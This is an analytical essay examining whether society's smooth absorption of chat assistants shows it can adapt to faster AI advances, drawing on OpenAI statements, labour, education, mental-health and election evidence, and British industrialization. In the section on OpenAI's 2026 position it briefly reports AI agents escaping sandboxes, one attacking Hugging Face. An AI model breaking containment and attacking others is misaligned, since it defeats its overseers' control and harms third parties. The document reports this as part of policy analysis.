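# Does society's smooth absorption of past AI advances show that it will adapt to faster ones?

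## What is the argument from past absorption?

The argument from past absorption is that society will cope with future advances in artificial intelligence (AI) because it coped with earlier ones. People usually make it in passing. When OpenAI released the chat assistant ChatGPT in November 2022, commentators predicted trouble for schools, office jobs and elections. Hundreds of millions of people went on to use ChatGPT or one of its rivals, and schools stayed open. So when somebody warns that the next systems will be much more capable, or will arrive much faster, a common reply is that people said the same last time and everyone adjusted.

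A government that accepts this reply and expects society to adjust on its own has little reason to slow AI development or to pay for defences in advance. Such caution would needlessly delay useful medicine and science if the reply is right, but if it is wrong, people may find out only after the harm has happened.

### Terms

*Absorption* means that a new technology comes into wide use without widespread breakdown of the institutions it affects, an outcome that observers can check for afterwards. *Adaptability* is a society's capacity to change its rules, skills and defences in time to limit the harm a new technology does. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes this capacity as a loop in which society forecasts and assesses the risks, works out possible responses, puts suitable ones in place and measures whether they work. A society that can keep running the loop counts as "resilient".

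Other writers distinguish absorption from adaptation slightly differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, lists resisting, absorbing, recovering from and adapting to a shock as separate parts of resilience. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) points to a tension between coping, which preserves a system as it is, and adapting, which may mean changing it. The distinction matters here because absorption can happen without much adaptability. If a town stays dry for ten years because the river never rises, its residents still don't know whether the flood wall works.

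A *capability jump* is a large, quick increase in what AI systems can do. A *rapid takeoff* is a period in which AI capabilities grow much faster than before, for example because AI does much of the research that improves AI. People can have years to adjust after a single jump, but in a rapid takeoff the next jump may arrive while they are still dealing with the last.

### The premises

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

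1. Earlier AI advances were large.
2. Society absorbed them without crisis.
3. Future advances will resemble them in the ways that matter.
4. So society will absorb those too.

Premise 1 is easy to overlook, but the argument needs it. If the earlier advances were small, or had small effects, their absorption is little evidence that society can absorb a large one. The argument depends most on premise 3, where the phrase "in the ways that matter" covers three unstated claims: that future advances will come at a pace people can follow, that their harms will be of a familiar kind, and that mistakes will show up early enough for someone to fix them.

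Moving from premise 2 to the conclusion also requires the unstated assumption that society absorbed earlier AI *because* it is adaptable. The record would look just as smooth if the real reason were that few people used the technology for anything serious, or that nobody with bad intentions got round to using it, but it would then not support the forecast that society will absorb later AI.

### A weak and a strong version

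The conclusion that society will adapt has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that some adaptation will happen, such as legislators passing laws, schools changing their exams, and firms retraining staff or hiring different people. The strong version is that adaptation will happen in time to prevent serious harm, however fast the change.

Hardly anyone disputes the weak version, which can be true even if society adapts only after a disaster. London adapted to cholera by building sewers, after epidemics had killed tens of thousands of people. Let *r* be the time from the appearance of a new capability until an effective remedy is in place, and *h* the time until that capability does serious harm. The weak version needs only that *r* is finite. The strong version needs *r* < *h* for every capability that could do serious harm, however quickly such capabilities appear. Past cases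 in which people eventually adjusted are evidence that *r* is finite. They support the strong version only if the remedy prevented serious harm that would otherwise have occurred.

Only the strong version supports the conclusion people usually want, that there is no need to slow down or prepare. People can be tempted to gather evidence for the weak version and then set policy as if they had established the strong one.

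Some positions fit neither. In October 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the "world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology" (Tangermann, 2026, *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*). This is a judgement about harms and benefits. Someone can hold it while expecting society to adapt late, provided the harms are small enough to be worth bearing, and past absorption can't settle how large they will be.

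### Who argues this way

Altman gave the fullest statement of the argument in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay of June 2025. He wrote that the takeoff towards superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) had already begun and was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He considered the advances so far large, with ChatGPT already in some sense more powerful than any human who has ever lived, but wrote that "after some initial shock, most of us are pretty used to it". He expected technological progress to keep accelerating along the same curve, which looks steep ahead and flat behind, and people to remain "capable of adapting to almost anything". As a precedent, he pointed to the way work changed after the Industrial Revolution.

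Altman is more guarded in the essay than its most quotable lines suggest. He expected "whole classes of jobs going away" and some things to "go really wrong". His plan would first solve the alignment problem by guaranteeing that AI systems act towards what people collectively want over the long term. It would then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, with society learning as it goes and getting "maximum upside and minimal downside". His remark that society "adapts quickly" belongs to this second stage, so he came close to the strong version, but only for aligned AI.

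Altman also gave a reason to doubt premise 3. If AI lets researchers do a decade's work in a year, or in a month, the rate of progress will "obviously be quite different", and nobody has yet adapted to such a rate.

Six months earlier, in December 2024, Altman had made a similar forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person. As Heath reported for The Verge, Altman guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less", with the world going on in mostly the same way. In the same answer, he said that many of the safety concerns don't arise at the AGI moment, and that there is a long continuation from AGI to superintelligence. Taken at face value, this limits what a calm arrival of AGI could prove, because many of the dangers would come later.

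OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) makes the argument from past absorption using the Turing test. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine could count as thinking if, in written conversation, a questioner could not tell it from a person. OpenAI wrote that when computers passed the popular version of this test, "not much about the world changed". It forecast that daily life would keep feeling "surprisingly constant" because the way people live has a lot of inertia.

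This is probably the most appealing form of the argument, since most readers can check it against their own lives. But it puts premises 1 and 2 in tension, because if the world changed little, it is easier to believe that society absorbed the advance, but there was also less to absorb. OpenAI wrote in the same post that the gap between how most people use AI and what AI can do is "immense". If so, society has so far adjusted to how people use AI, which is a smaller adjustment than adapting to its capabilities.

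In the post, OpenAI described two schools of thought. The first is the "normal technology" view, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued for under that name. In this view, AI spreads as the printing press and the internet did, people have a chance to adapt, and conventional policy works. OpenAI thought this view fit AI at roughly its capability at the time, and concluded that most developers and deployments should face minimal additional regulation. In the second school, superintelligence develops and spreads faster than anything humanity has seen before, and society would struggle to adapt in the "normal way". OpenAI added that typical regulation could not be expected to do much in that case, and that governments and AI companies would need to coordinate more closely across countries on dangers such as bioterrorism and self-improving AI. It did not say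 which school was right about the years ahead. In effect, OpenAI accepted premise 2 and left premise 3 open.

Outside the industry, the argument tends to draw on a longer history. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, Schlott (2026) granted that AI threatens to upend how people live, work and even think, but offered history as "a helpful guide" to times that feel unprecedented, because technology has made lives better. In *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, the Irish technology writer Kitson (2026) emphasized failed warnings, noting that newspapers in the 1940s called the first electronic computers "the controlled monster" and worried about the day the monster took control. A columnist in The Washington Times (2026) came close to stating premise 3 outright, seeing no reason to think that AI would differ from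 earlier progress. But the columnist was making the weak version of the argument, which includes harms. Progress has brought disparities in wealth and opportunity before, so AI should be expected to bring them again.

Choosing which history to use involves a trade-off between the number of cases and their similarity to faster AI advances. The general history of technology offers many cases over two centuries or more, but a loom or a car is not much like a system that can help design its successor. Chat assistants are a closer match, but their history is only four years long.

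### Iterative deployment

OpenAI's policy of *iterative deployment* also relies on adaptation. The company releases successively stronger systems so that society can adjust step by step. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) explains that OpenAI expected powerful AI to make the world change much faster, and thought it better to adjust to that change gradually. Each release would give people, policymakers and institutions time to see what the systems do, experience the benefits and downsides, adapt the economy and write rules "while the stakes are relatively low". Developers would apply what they learned from one release to the next. OpenAI wanted to minimize the number of situations in which the world gets only "one shot to get it right".

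In the 2023 document, OpenAI also said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. It expected the last stages of the transition to go quickly even if the beginning was slow. It wrote that "slowing down may be important to give society enough time to adapt", which it would not have written if it believed the strong version of the argument.

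Two years later, the company tied the policy to a view of how AI progresses. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, explained that the company used to picture AGI as a sudden moment and now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In a "discontinuous" world, today's systems are at best practice for the real event, while in a "continuous" one, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, which is premise 3 in engineering terms.

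The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk, published *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* in its single-author series. The response points out that forecasters call progress "continuous" when it follows the trend that past data would suggest. Such a trend can still be very steep. OpenAI's own page forecast that the world after AGI would differ more from today's than today's does from the 1500s, and that the transformation would start within a few years. Being able to predict such a change does not make it manageable. The objection seems right, because the argument from past absorption often treats "no sudden break" as if it meant "slow enough to handle". OpenAI had already conceded part of the point, writing that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future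 ones.

People disagree about the policy's history. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious use. The March 2025 page presented this as the outsized caution appropriate to a discontinuous world. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2 "in a concerning way" (Fortune, 2025). A year later, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that the fear was "in retrospect" misplaced, but that it had led OpenAI to iterative deployment. His judgment is itself a small argument from past absorption, in which the lack of bad consequences shows that there was nothing to fear.

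In *Ten years* (2025), OpenAI's tenth-anniversary retrospective, Altman called the policy "one of our best decisions ever" and said it had become the industry standard. He also said the world had done "a good job so far of mitigating the potential downsides".

Even if he was right, the success supports the argument from past absorption less than it appears to. Iterative deployment was meant to keep the steps small. If society coped because the steps were small, the record is evidence that society copes with small steps, and someone has to keep them small. A company can do that for its own releases, but it has much less influence over its rivals' releases, or over the pace of research once AI does much of the work.

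### OpenAI's position by November 2026

In 2026, statements from OpenAI and its charitable foundation put more emphasis on the conditions for adaptation. Altman wrote in *Our principles* in April that society has to contend with each successive level of capability, that this "requires time", and that there would probably be periods in which serious problems had to be solved before OpenAI went further. Wojciech Zaremba, writing for the foundation in *Resilience in the age of AI*, set the goal that society's ability to harness AI should grow as fast as AI's capabilities. He announced a programme to bring this about, which treats adaptability as something people have to build.

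In July an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Days later Sam Altman said in a podcast interview, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, noted that in Altman's version the transformation begins while people are in control and daily life still seems normal. That would weaken the argument from past absorption, because if daily life should seem normal when a transformation begins, its normality isn't good evidence that the transformation will be gentle.

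In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a training sandbox. That month Altman backed a call by Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, to slow AI development. Altman also told the United Nations Security Council that nobody should train a system without a strong case that it would stay under human control. Early in November he wrote that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress" (Free Press Journal, *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*, 2026).

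On 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned this into a proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and companies would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that the test for the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor what models do. Because Altman and Brockman did not say where that threshold should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it, the proposal is better evidence of their beliefs than of how AI companies will be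 restrained.

Their view has changed in one important respect. *The Gentle Singularity* proposed solving alignment first and then spreading superintelligence widely, trusting society to adapt. In the new post, quoted in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Altman and Brockman warned that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Past some level of capability, they no longer count on people to adapt, so they think the technology has to wait until people are ready. That amounts to giving up premise 3 for systems above that level, and with it the strong version of the conclusion.

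The proposal leaves much of the earlier claim intact. It doesn't dispute premises 1 and 2, and it still calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Moving from threshold to threshold is iterative deployment with a gate at each step. The limits are aimed at loss of control, and they would do little about a system that people can monitor well but that puts many of them out of work within two years. For harms of that sort, Altman's trust in adaptation is roughly unchanged since 2025. In some ways he has returned to OpenAI's 2023 view that society might need a slower pace.

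### Where the argument is open to test

Altman's change of mind does not refute the argument, which many people hold for their own reasons. Premise 2 depends partly on whether chat assistants in fact arrived without a crisis and how smoothly societies absorbed the earlier technologies that Schlott and Kitson have in mind. It also depends on how well people interpret the historical record, since hindsight can make a rough transition look smooth. A society may have avoided disaster through resilience or luck, which matters for the argument's unstated step from absorption to adaptability.

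Premises 1 and 3 together raise the question of what a run of smooth cases can prove about a larger jump. Slow adoption is the best support for premise 3, because a capability that takes decades to spread leaves society decades to adjust, even if it appeared overnight. Whether the conclusion holds in its strong version or only in its weak one depends on what happens when AI changes faster than institutions respond. How strongly past absorption supports the conclusion depends on all of these issues.

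## Were chat assistants absorbed without crisis?

Premise 2 is that society absorbed earlier AI advances without crisis. People usually have in mind the spread of chat assistants. *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (Tech.eu, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gives a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users in all by September 2026, or about one in seven people worldwide.

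Employers also adopted generative AI (software that produces text, images or code). Genre and Parpais surveyed about 7,000 French firms for France's central bank in early 2026, and two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees reported using it, mainly in support functions. In Canada, the share of workers using it on the job rose from 17% in September 2024 to 30% in July 2025, according to HRD's *Generative AI use at work nearly doubled in a year*.

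User counts do not distinguish someone who asks for a recipe once a week from a company that has rebuilt its customer service around AI. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (June 2026), a paper from the French treasury, still described adoption by firms as modest. So although chat assistants are widely used, much of that use may be shallow.

### What would count as a crisis

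If absorption means wide use without a widespread breakdown of institutions, then a crisis means that breakdown. An institution breaks down when it stops doing its main job for a large share of the people who rely on it and doesn't recover within a few weeks. The labour market would have broken down if people across the economy had lost their jobs and could not find others. Education would have broken down if schools had closed or employers had stopped trusting qualifications. An election would have broken down if fabricated material had decided the result, or if the public could no longer tell who had won.

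This is a high bar, and a fair one for a claim about society as a whole, but the answer depends heavily on whom one counts. When a factory closes, national unemployment barely moves, though the town around it may never recover. The people whom chat assistants have hurt, such as graduates looking for a first job, translators, and teenagers in distress, are harder to see than a factory town because they are scattered. The record therefore has to be checked both for whole societies and for the groups most affected.

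### The alarm of early 2023

The fears of early 2023 were fairly specific, so we can check what became of them. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks that January and dropped the ban in May. At the end of March, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in the country. The authority objected that OpenAI had no evident legal basis for training its models on personal data, that ChatGPT gave out false information about people, and that nothing kept children from using it. OpenAI restored service on 28 April, after it had explained its use of data more fully, given people a way to object to it, and added a screen where users declared their age.

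On 22 March 2023, shortly before the Italian order, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no laboratory paused. The signatories worried about propaganda flooding information channels, jobs being automated, machine minds replacing human ones, and humans losing control of civilization.

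Chat assistants are a reasonable test of the letter's worries about propaganda and jobs, but a poor test of its other two, because the letter was about systems that did not yet exist. Nearly four years of experience with chat assistants can't refute a warning about their successors. The companies have even come to share the worry about control, after incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. People who remember the spring of the letter as a panic over nothing may be misremembering it.

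OpenAI answered Italy's complaints about data with new notices and settings, but the complaint about children turned out to be too serious to resolve with a tick-box.

### Work

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from American payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms employing over 26 million people. They followed a fixed set of those firms monthly from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by "exposure", an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or speed up.

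Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The economists concluded that there was no sign of widespread job losses from AI. On that broad question, the payroll data support premise 2.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the three less exposed groups. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace, at 89% of its starting level rather than 110%. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Workers over 30 or so showed no comparable gap, even in the same occupations.

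The same records also show how a group can lose jobs without the loss being visible in total employment. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the exposed occupations. An 11% fall in employment among those young workers removes roughly 0.6% of all jobs in the sample, and total employment grew by ten times as much over the same period.

Firms brought this about mostly by hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Those already in such jobs did not leave or lose them at a higher rate than before, and base pay hardly changed. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly have AI do tasks for them, judging by records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude. In occupations where people mainly use AI to help with their own work, the pattern was absent or mixed.

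It is less certain that AI caused the gap. Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists blamed rising interest rates, but adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to rates barely changes the estimate. Adjusting for education makes a bigger difference. Exposed jobs tend to need a degree, and accounting for that cuts the relative fall in the most exposed fifth from about 18 percentage points to 9. It isn't obvious which number to prefer, because if AI is good at the kind of knowledge universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

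The pandemic also makes the fall in young people's employment harder to interpret. Their employment in the most exposed occupations rose sharply relative to the least exposed until mid-2020. About 13 points of the later 30-point fall only reversed that rise, and the other 17 or so took relative employment below its level before the rise.

The study's results fit least well with those of a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a gap statistically indistinguishable from zero. ADP's clients are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations, so the true national effect may well be smaller than 19%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their figures as early warning signs, not as estimates of what AI has caused. However, SIEPR, Stanford's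 institute for economic policy research, points to other studies that found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain.

French data show much the same pattern. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, combines administrative records of people starting and leaving jobs with the central bank's survey of firms' use of AI. The data run from January 2019 to March 2026. Among people aged 21 to 29, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include translators, journalists and word-processing operators, fell by 28% from November 2022, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed. That comes to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations.

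Young people's departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and by 6% in the least exposed. Because fewer departures offset lower hiring, this helps to explain why total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms, as the Banque de France noted. People who already have jobs may notice nothing unusual even when those looking for a first job find few openings.

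A Statistics Canada study, however, found little evidence that AI caused a fall in youth hiring in Canada, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics reported in November 2026 in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

An earlier study for the same agency, Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), similarly found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of exposure to AI. Growth was weaker for people aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49, which fits the American pattern. But it was also weaker for people without a bachelor's degree, as Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* noted,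 and they are less likely to hold the exposed jobs. Mehdi and Frenette could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States. According to *The Weakest Link*, a report from the Centre for the Study of Living Standards in Ottawa, a slowing economy is clearly part of the reason for young Canadians' difficulties.

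These results can be reconciled, because a weak economy can depress youth hiring everywhere while AI depresses it somewhat more in exposed jobs. France looks like such a case, since hiring fell in both exposed and other occupations. The Bank of Canada found a hint of the same pattern in Canada, where unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations since 2019, although workers in those occupations leave or lose their jobs at about the same rate as workers in other occupations. This trend is measured from three years before ChatGPT's release, so AI may not explain all of it.

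Employment has fallen in two occupations where the change is further along. In computer programming, INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, observed that employment had turned down over two years in both France and the United States while the sector's value added kept rising. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, 2026) reports that worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Workforce data firms like Revelio rely heavily on online professional profiles, which may cover call-centre staff in poorer countries badly.

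The decline in call centres began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. The Philippines, a centre of the industry, doesn't fit the trend so far. Its trade association counted about 60,000 more workers in contact centres and business services in 2025, The Straits Times (2026) reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*

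A fall of 5.3% in under three years is slow for a business that loses many of its staff every year anyway. None of this comes close to a crisis in the labour market as a whole. But the way people enter certain careers has probably changed, and the American gap was still widening when last measured.

### Education

Schools and universities stayed open, and those that banned chat assistants in early 2023 soon replaced the bans with rules about permitted use. Assessment was a harder problem, because a teacher can judge a student's ability from a take-home essay only if the student wrote it, and teachers could no longer safely assume that once students had chat assistants.

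Use of generative AI became nearly universal among British undergraduates within two years. *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025), a survey of about a thousand of them for the Higher Education Policy Institute, found that 88% had used generative AI for their assessments, up from 53% a year earlier. Much of this use was legitimate, such as asking for an explanation of a concept, but universities could not tell legitimate use from cheating. *Revealed: Thousands of UK university students caught cheating using AI* (The Guardian, 2025) used universities' records to count almost 7,000 proven cases in the academic year 2023–24, or about 5 for every 1,000 students.

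An experiment at the University of Reading suggests how many cases of AI cheating go unproven. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe and colleagues (2024) invented 33 psychology students and submitted AI-written answers to unsupervised online exams in their names. The markers, who did not know about the test, failed to flag 94% of the submissions and on average gave the submissions better grades than real students received.

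Institutions responded mostly by supervising students as they worked. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that sales of blue books, the stapled booklets in which American students write exams by hand, had risen more than 30% at Texas A&M University and 80% at the University of California, Berkeley, over two academic years. The University of Sydney now divides assessments into supervised ones, where it can forbid AI, and open ones, where it assumes students will use it. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, a global professional body, announced in December 2025 that it would end most remote exams from March 2026 because it could no longer keep up with cheating.

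This is real adaptation, but it had drawbacks. Remote exams had let people sit a professional qualification from home, which mattered to those who live far from a test centre or care for someone. Students who sit an exam in a hall instead of writing a long essay are rewarded for recall and speed, and lose the weeks they would have had to read, draft and change their mind. The remedy also can't fix earlier marks. Students graduated in 2023, 2024 and 2025 with marks based partly on work that nobody could authenticate then and nobody can check now.

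Lost learning is harder to measure than undetected cheating. The best evidence comes from a field experiment that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). Students practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chat assistant, with a version built to give hints rather than answers, or with only their books and notes. Those with the ordinary assistant did 48% better than the books-only group on the practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without AI, and they did not think they had learned less. Students who had used the hint-giving version avoided most of the harm.

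The experiment covered one subject over a few sessions, so it can't show how several years of such use affect a person's education. If the effect is large across a generation, employers will see it in the 2030s. Encouragingly, the experiment does show that the harm depends on how the software is built, but it also shows that students may not notice the harm.

### Users' mental health

Few commentators in late 2022 expected people to form attachments to chat assistants, or expected those attachments to lead to some of the technology's gravest harms. Character.AI, founded in 2021, let users talk at length with invented characters, and it became popular with teenagers. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued the company over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months in intense conversation with one of its characters. Other families also sued. Character.AI stopped open-ended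 chats for users under 18 in November 2025, and in January 2026 it and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle with several of the families.

Character.AI, once valued at over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the sale of its most sensitive asset, its users' conversations, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said that the service would keep running and that the buyer would receive adult users' data, but not the accounts or data of under-18s.

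General-purpose assistants have had similar cases. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over their son's death, and OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. The company estimated that October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week.

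Suicidal thoughts are common, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many people in distress, and some may have found the assistant helpful. OpenAI's estimate measures how many people bring such thoughts to ChatGPT, and nobody has good figures on how many it makes better or worse. Courts have not established cause either, because the settled cases ended without a ruling on it.

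Even so, this is the clearest case of the whole-society test missing something serious. National health services were not overwhelmed, but a small number of families lost a child. Minors had been using the products for years, and companies changed them only after those deaths became public. In 2023, Italy's regulator had accepted an age declaration in which children reported their own age. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.

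### Elections and information

Many people expected the propaganda flood that the pause letter warned of to come in 2024, when countries with about half the world's population held national elections. It began that January, two days before the New Hampshire primary, when thousands of voters received a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. A political consultant had commissioned the call. Less than three weeks later, the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, ruled that a 1991 law on automated calls covered AI-generated voices.

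Less happened after that than people had feared. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported in December 2024 that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that its fact-checkers had rated on elections, politics and social topics during the major votes. This figure leaves out anything the fact-checkers didn't see. Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue that AI is a "normal technology", examined 78 known political uses of fabricated media for *We looked at 78 election deepfakes* (2024). They found no intent to deceive in half of them. For instance, a campaign might use a synthetic voice to translate a speech. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

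They argue that a shortage of false material never limited propaganda. People mostly believe falsehoods that suit the side they already favour, and there were already plenty of those. If they are right, society's adaptation had little to do with why the feared flood didn't arrive.

By the November 2026 midterm elections, attention had moved to people who ask an assistant for help and get a wrong answer. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports a poll in which 21% of American adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) describes tests of seven chatbots, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, on practical questions such as where and when to vote. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's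 Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the regular website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers.

Errors like these are unlikely to swing an election, since they don't consistently favour one party. They can still keep an individual from voting, and a person who turns up after the deadline may never learn that the assistant was the reason. The harm is modest, and companies can address it by sending users to the official source, but four years after ChatGPT's release, some of the largest AI companies were not doing so reliably.

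### How far "without crisis" is true

The outcomes fall into four groups, which bear on the argument from past absorption in different ways.

| Outcome | Main examples | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Harms that never came | Mass unemployment; elections decided by fabricated media | Mistaken forecasts, or conditions that happened to be mild |
| Harms avoided or limited by deliberate effort | Cloned voices in automated calls; some cheating, through supervised exams | Adaptability |
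| Harms that fell on a few | Deaths of young users; call-centre workers who moved to worse-paid jobs; voters given wrong information | Absorption by society, at a cost to particular people |
| Harms still unfolding | Fewer first jobs in exposed occupations; skills that students did not acquire | Nothing settled yet |

Some of these placements are debatable. Mass unemployment may belong in the last row, since the change described in the American and French studies was still under way when their data ended. Research mathematics, which AI upended in the autumn of 2026, is not in the table because the systems responsible were far stronger than the chat assistants this section covers. It is also hard to distinguish a harm that never came from one that somebody prevented, because prevention leaves few traces. AI companies train their assistants to refuse many requests for help with fraud or propaganda,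 and nobody knows how much worse 2024 would have been if they hadn't.

Only the second row directly supports the claim that society is adaptable, and it has fewer entries than the argument needs. Its strongest entry is the ruling on cloned voices. The regulator acted 18 days after the New Hampshire calls, before the practice could become routine. It could act quickly because an old law already applied. With companion chatbots, Character.AI closed open-ended chats to minors 21 months after the Florida boy's death, so in the strong version's terms, the remedy took longer to arrive than the serious harm did. Universities fall somewhere in between, since they found a workable answer after two or three years of unreliable marks.

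As of late 2026, societies as a whole have absorbed chat assistants without crisis. The assistants reached more than a billion people, and no major institution stopped working. People are right to cite this against the direst predictions of 2023. On the evidence so far, the fears about jobs and elections were too strong or too early.

Not every group absorbed chat assistants without crisis, and the exceptions affect how much premise 2 can support. Society as a whole stayed calm partly because the people hurt were few, young or scattered, and because employers could leave posts unfilled without dismissing anyone. If an advance affected experienced workers as chat assistants have apparently affected 22-year-olds, the effect would appear in employment totals at once, because workers over 25 hold more than nine-tenths of the jobs in the ADP sample.

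## How smoothly did societies adapt to earlier technologies?

Economists have closely studied the older precedent that Altman cited, job change after the Industrial Revolution, as well as several later transitions. In the best-documented cases, they can follow what happened to particular workers as well as to the whole economy.

Researchers tend to pick transitions that hurt somebody, so a handful of well-studied cases can't show how painful the average new technology is. But these cases do clarify what "society adapted" means in practice.

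### British industrialization

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared British output per worker with real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living). Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% but real wages rose by only 12%. Real wages did not grow at all from 1800 to 1830, as the famous inventions of the Industrial Revolution came into use. Between 1840 and 1900, however, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the pause after Friedrich Engels, whose book on the misery of English workers came out in 1845, about when wages were starting to catch up.

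In Allen's explanation, new machinery increased the demand for capital, and the profit rate rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Owners invested part of their profits, but wages began to rise in line with productivity only once there was enough capital to make full use of the technology. Other historians put more weight on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and tariffs on imported grain, which made food expensive.

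The size of the pause is disputed. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, repeated the comparison with newer estimates of national output and found a smaller gap, with output per worker rising 43.9% and real earnings 27.1% between 1770 and 1840. He also found that labour's share of national income hardly changed, whereas Allen estimated that it fell from about 60% to about half. Workers could keep their share and still buy little more, because the prices of British products such as cotton cloth fell relative to the cost of living. In Crafts's figures, profits grew at the expense of landowners' rents.

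Some estimates of wage growth are higher still. For 1780 to 1840, Crafts cites 35% from Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf and 46.5% from Gregory Clark, though he sees no good reason to prefer their wage data. Even Clark's figure is little more than 0.6% a year, well below the 1.6% a year in Allen's series for 1860 to 1900. The dispute is therefore mostly about who received the early gains.

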